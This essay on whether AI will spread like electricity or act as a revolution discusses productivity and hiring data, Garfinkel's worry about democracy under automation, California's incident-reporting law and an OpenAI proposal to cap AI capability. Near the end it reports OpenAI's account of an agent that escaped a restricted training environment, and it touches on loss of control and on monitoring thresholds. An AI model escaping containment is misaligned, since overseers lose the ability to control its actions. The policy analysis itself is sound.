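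The case for faster adoption depends on how capable AI becomes. An electric motor did one thing, and factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of it. A system that could do everything an employee does would need less preparation, because firms already know how to take on a new employee. It could read the same documents, use the same software and report to the same manager. The history of electrification is therefore a better guide to AI that does part of a job than to AI that replaces the worker, which is Garfinkel's condition. Narayanan's other obstacles would still apply. The law forbids some uses of AI, and much professional knowledge exists only in practitioners' heads.

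The most important change in Narayanan and Kapoor's position concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They gave it little space in their September 2025 guide because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the technology, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved this exception into his main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He still denies that such a breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. He considers self-improving AI, human-like AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence to be separate things, none of which implies any of the others.

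### Evidence from 2026

AI research is the field where replacing human labour would matter most for speed, and Narayanan notes that many companies say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement. His team has been testing how well AI agents do open-ended research. It gives them a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem from a paper that has been written but not yet published, so they cannot find the answer online. The researchers who wrote the paper have thought about the problem for months, and they judge the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in August 2026, is based on two case studies. Two cases are few, but they suggest that open-ended work was still a bottleneck in AI research in the summer of 2026, which bears on Garfinkel's condition that AI takes over human labour.

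Software development provides the best measurements of a bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40%. The total increase was 140% when developers also had interactive agents, and 180% when they had autonomous agents as well.

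The increase in software that reached users was much smaller. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Narayanan's breakdown of software engineers' work helps explain the gap. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If every program still needs all of that other work, an engineer who could write code instantly would finish at most 50% more programs in the same time.

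Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other. The model above assumes 0.5. With 0.25, its formula becomes Y = (∫ 1/x_i³ di)^(-1/3), and automating 90% of tasks raises output only 2.2-fold if workers stay in their current tasks and about 22-fold if they all move to the tasks that aren't automated. An estimate from software may not apply to a whole economy, but it suggests that the model's tenfold and hundredfold gains are optimistic.

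The study supports Garfinkel's claim that general purpose technologies change things gradually. It is weaker evidence on whether AI will eventually replace human labour, because the bottlenecks in the study are tasks that people do now, and the data don't show that people will keep doing them.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the effects should appear in employment records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026. Within each age group, they compared employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in less exposed occupations. They found no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. This gap has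 widened steadily since August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

One would expect this if AI were taking over the simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff made the decisions and checked the work, but other explanations are possible. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain from 2022, though ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Narayanan says that whenever he and Kapoor looked into a company that blamed AI for job cuts in software, they found it was under financial pressure. But financial pressure would not explain why the youngest workers in exposed jobs fared so much worse than their older colleagues.

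For Garfinkel's condition, it matters where the young people who were not hired went. If they found work in less exposed occupations, as workers displaced by earlier machines did, a 19% gap is compatible with AI being an ordinary general purpose technology. If AI then spreads into those occupations too, workers will have fewer occupations to move to.

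## What the argument implies for governance

The abstract of Garfinkel's chapter sets no priorities for governance, but his two categories suggest different ones. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), regulation can take hold gradually if AI follows the path of electricity or computing, but familiar laws and governance tools could quickly become obsolete if AI marks a real break from the past.

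### Adapting one sector at a time

A general purpose technology reaches industries at different times and needs different complementary innovations in each. Much of its governance therefore falls to existing bodies, such as medical regulators, financial supervisors and education ministries. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against rules that are too coarse. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", for example, covers both software that decides who gets a policy and software that only turns scanned forms into text.

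Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help AI spread, because slow adoption delays its benefits. A US law made electronic signatures legally valid in 2000, which helped people trust online commerce. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. They recommend public spending on things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as worker training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid.

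Slow adoption doesn't delay every risk. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the same two writers acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of changing an organisation. A hospital might need years to make good use of AI, but criminals with access to a capable model could use it to attack the hospital's computers immediately. The history of factory electrification is therefore a poor guide to how quickly governments need to deal with misuse.

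### Who holds power when most work is no longer needed

If AI took over most human work, it could also change who holds political power. In a post on his personal blog, Garfinkel argued that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, and that automation could help cause this.

Garfinkel noted that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past couple of centuries. A few small states had democratic elements, notably in ancient Greece, but tended to lose these as they expanded or came under the influence of larger powers. Two centuries is a short time, and other trends of that length have reversed. Witch-hunting, for example, grew rapidly in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had essentially vanished by the early eighteenth.

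To explain why democracy spread when it did, Garfinkel used a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy, they argue, but they resist less if they come to fear voters less or revolts more. Industrialisation may have had both effects:

- A landowner could lose everything to land reform, because land is easy to divide. A car factory is hard to divide without reducing its output, and its owner can threaten to build elsewhere.
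- Employers gain from an educated workforce, so tax-funded schools benefit them as well as the voters who ask for them.
- People in cities can organise more easily, mass armies depend on conscripts, and unrest does more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

Automation could remove these supports. If machines did the work and the fighting, nobody could exert pressure by striking or refusing conscription. If machines also suppressed protests, elites would have little reason to fear a revolt. They would gain nothing from educating people whose labour had no value. They would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments might well vote for radical redistribution.

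Garfinkel estimated that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies. He was less sure of the explanation, writing that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and that this one neglects culture and can't explain many historical cases on its own.

One commenter thought four in five was too confident. Garfinkel had written that trends lasting centuries often reverse, but the commenter objected that "often" could mean a few dozen cases out of a very large number, and that some such trends have continued to the present. The commenter suggested staying closer to 50/50 until someone had studied the question more carefully. Garfinkel welcomed the point and said he would like to see a database of such trends. He added that historians may have under-recorded short-lived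 trends in older periods, which would make trends look more durable than they were.

The economic part of the argument has two other weaknesses. It explains why elites would refuse to grant democracy better than it explains how they would abolish it. Voters in an established democracy would still have power when automation arrived, and they could use it to spread the ownership of machines before their labour lost its value. The argument also holds only if automation is nearly complete, because any people still needed for essential tasks can strike.

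Dafoe has a similar worry. He writes that the past two centuries favoured labour and liberal institutions, arguably because production and war with new technologies depended on them, and that this may not continue indefinitely. His view is not independent support for Garfinkel's, since Garfinkel thanks Dafoe in his post for conversations about the political effects of AI.

### Why a revolution need not benefit people

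Garfinkel told Monrad and Stehlík that people shouldn't assume periods of radical change turn out well. He thinks the Industrial Revolution was quite good for living standards and political liberty, although inequality between countries began to grow. Farming, by contrast, seems to have left people much less healthy and less free.

The table below is adapted from slides by Garfinkel, in *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where he compares the three kinds of society.

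| | Foragers | Farmers | Industrial societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | By consensus | Strict hierarchy, seldom democracy | Hierarchy, but often with democracy |
| Standard of living | Low and flat | Low and flat | High and still improving |
| Forced labour | Rare | Common | Rare |
| Inequality | Low or medium | High | High |
| Violence between individuals | Probably high | Moderate | Low |

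Even farming did not make everything worse, since violence probably fell. But the agricultural and industrial revolutions had such different results that they give no reason to presume a third would be good for most people.

Technology may determine institutions less strictly than the regularities in the table suggest. Garfinkel describes the possibility that it had these effects only because competition guided the earlier transitions. If so, countries that coordinated could avoid changes that would otherwise be nearly inevitable. He considers such coordination more plausible now than in earlier eras, and sees this as a possible reason to build stronger global institutions. He leaves open whether countries could sustain it indefinitely.

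### Whether anyone can steer the change

Even if a technology is certain to change the world, people may not be able to influence how. Garfinkel (2018) made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, addressing effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them reasoned that the long-term future matters most, that technology will shape it, and that AI will probably shape it more than almost anything else, so people should work on AI. He found the premises convincing but did not think the conclusion followed.

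Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialization to go well in a way that would still matter today. It is not clear that he could have done much. To have leverage over the distant future, in Garfinkel's sense, people need to find an outcome that is still undecided, will last once settled, and has long-run effects they can foresee. Few human choices have lasted for centuries, though the major religions are prominent exceptions.

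The argument concerns very long-run effects, so it doesn't count against policies that help people now. Someone in 1780 could have done a great deal for the people working in the early mills. In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation between Anderljung and Garfinkel, Garfinkel said it would have been ethically justified to try to stop Genghis Khan, but that the long-run effects are unclear because his conquests also established trade networks. He compared picturing a world without human labour to describing the internet in the 1500s, when someone might have imagined very fast carrier pigeons.

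A questioner at the 2018 talk objected that AI differs from the steam engine because it can solve problems itself. Garfinkel replied that people might eventually hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. That would be the kind of lasting outcome he is looking for. But he did not expect it anytime soon, and he said that if the handover took a thousand years, people today would have little say in how it went. How well the 1780 example applies therefore depends on timing. If the handover could happen within a few decades, the people now deciding how much authority to give AI systems would be in a much better position to influence it than the Englishman was to influence industrialization.

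Even so, in the same talk Garfinkel put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas", partly because he thought fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on them with very long-term effects in mind. When he spoke to Anderljung, he suggested that about one in five people focused on the long term should be thinking about AI, and guessed that more than half were. He wanted more of them to work out which risks mattered before putting large resources into any one. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2020) describes him as supporting the continued expansion of AI safety research.

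### Work that helps under either view

In 2018 Garfinkel hesitated to recommend substantive policies to governments, beyond steps such as strengthening their expertise and improving dialogue with the private sector. He told Monrad and Stehlík that one of the most important long-term problems is plausibly how to organise government and protect political freedom when most people can't contribute anything through work. But he thought policy work aimed directly at such problems was still too speculative, and favoured research that would be useful whichever risks turned out to be real.

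Part of this research is about credible commitments, which let a company or government show others that it is keeping a promise. For example, a laboratory could protect staff who tell outsiders about violations. Garfinkel also wanted research on how to make competition less adversarial. He accepted that competition was inevitable, but pointed out that even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control and a crisis hotline. Third, he suggested forecasting and better information about what rival groups are doing, since the United States repeatedly misjudged Soviet capabilities and intentions during the Cold War.

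Dafoe calls a similar approach "scalable governance", by which he means solving pressing problems in ways that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. For example, a regulator that learns to test today's medical AI would gain staff and methods that it could use to test more capable systems. But rules that rely on a person checking each decision would be of little use if AI made most decisions too quickly for anyone to follow.

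Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They list many measures that should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Their advice overlaps heavily with scalable governance and with Garfinkel's recommendations.

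The overlap does not include measures that reduce one kind of risk but increase another. Open models, which anyone can download and run, prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Limits on who may build or own powerful AI have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such limits, which they call nonproliferation, and cautiously favour openness and competition.

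In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harms before there is clear evidence of them, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through devices such as emergency declarations. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification should be. They point out that open models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them.

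This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the US federal government is bad at this. They also grant that a short delay can help defenders prepare.

Garfinkel's worry about democracy does not clearly favour strict control either. If the danger is that a small elite no longer needs everyone else, a policy that leaves powerful AI in few hands could make it worse. Expecting a revolution also does not commit anyone to heavy regulation now. LawAI, a legal research organisation, sees a real possibility that AI will bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. It discusses an approach, set out in *Radical Optionality*, of avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate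 later.

### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a reporting requirement that both sides can support. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, they must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

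The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* supports reporting of serious incidents involving frontier systems because governments need to know about them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, but they include reporting of adverse events among the measures that would help regardless of AI's future. Reporting also fits Garfinkel's interest in better information, and governments can require it without deciding whether AI is more like electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

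The details of the law still suit the stronger view better. The duty falls on the companies that build frontier models, so it usually would not cover an ordinary failure at a hospital or bank that uses one, the kind of failure that matters most if AI spreads slowly through existing organisations. The question about internal use is most important if companies are using powerful systems that the public has not seen.

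Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it makes it harder for outside researchers and other AI users to learn from the incidents.

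### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This proposal makes sense only if AI could greatly exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

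OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

The proposal is an attempt at the kind of credible commitment that Garfinkel wanted people to study. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. It says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a restricted training environment. But Constantin points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

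Garfinkel had told Monrad and Stehlík that agreements of this kind would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI leaves a small physical footprint, anyone can copy a system by sending a file, and the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses is likely to be blurry. A numerical score could make the boundary clearer, but it would not help an inspector find a model that a company had not declared.

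Narayanan and Kapoor would have a more basic objection, because they reject assumptions behind the usual idea of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project disagrees with them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the limits would address a danger that does not exist, though a voluntary agreement among companies would be much milder than the government restrictions the two oppose.

The proposal also leaves Garfinkel's question about democracy largely unanswered, even if superintelligence is possible. It limits how far AI may surpass people, but workers could lose their bargaining power to systems that only matched them at a lower cost. Most people could then lose their influence over the few who owned the AI, even if humanity kept control of the systems themselves.
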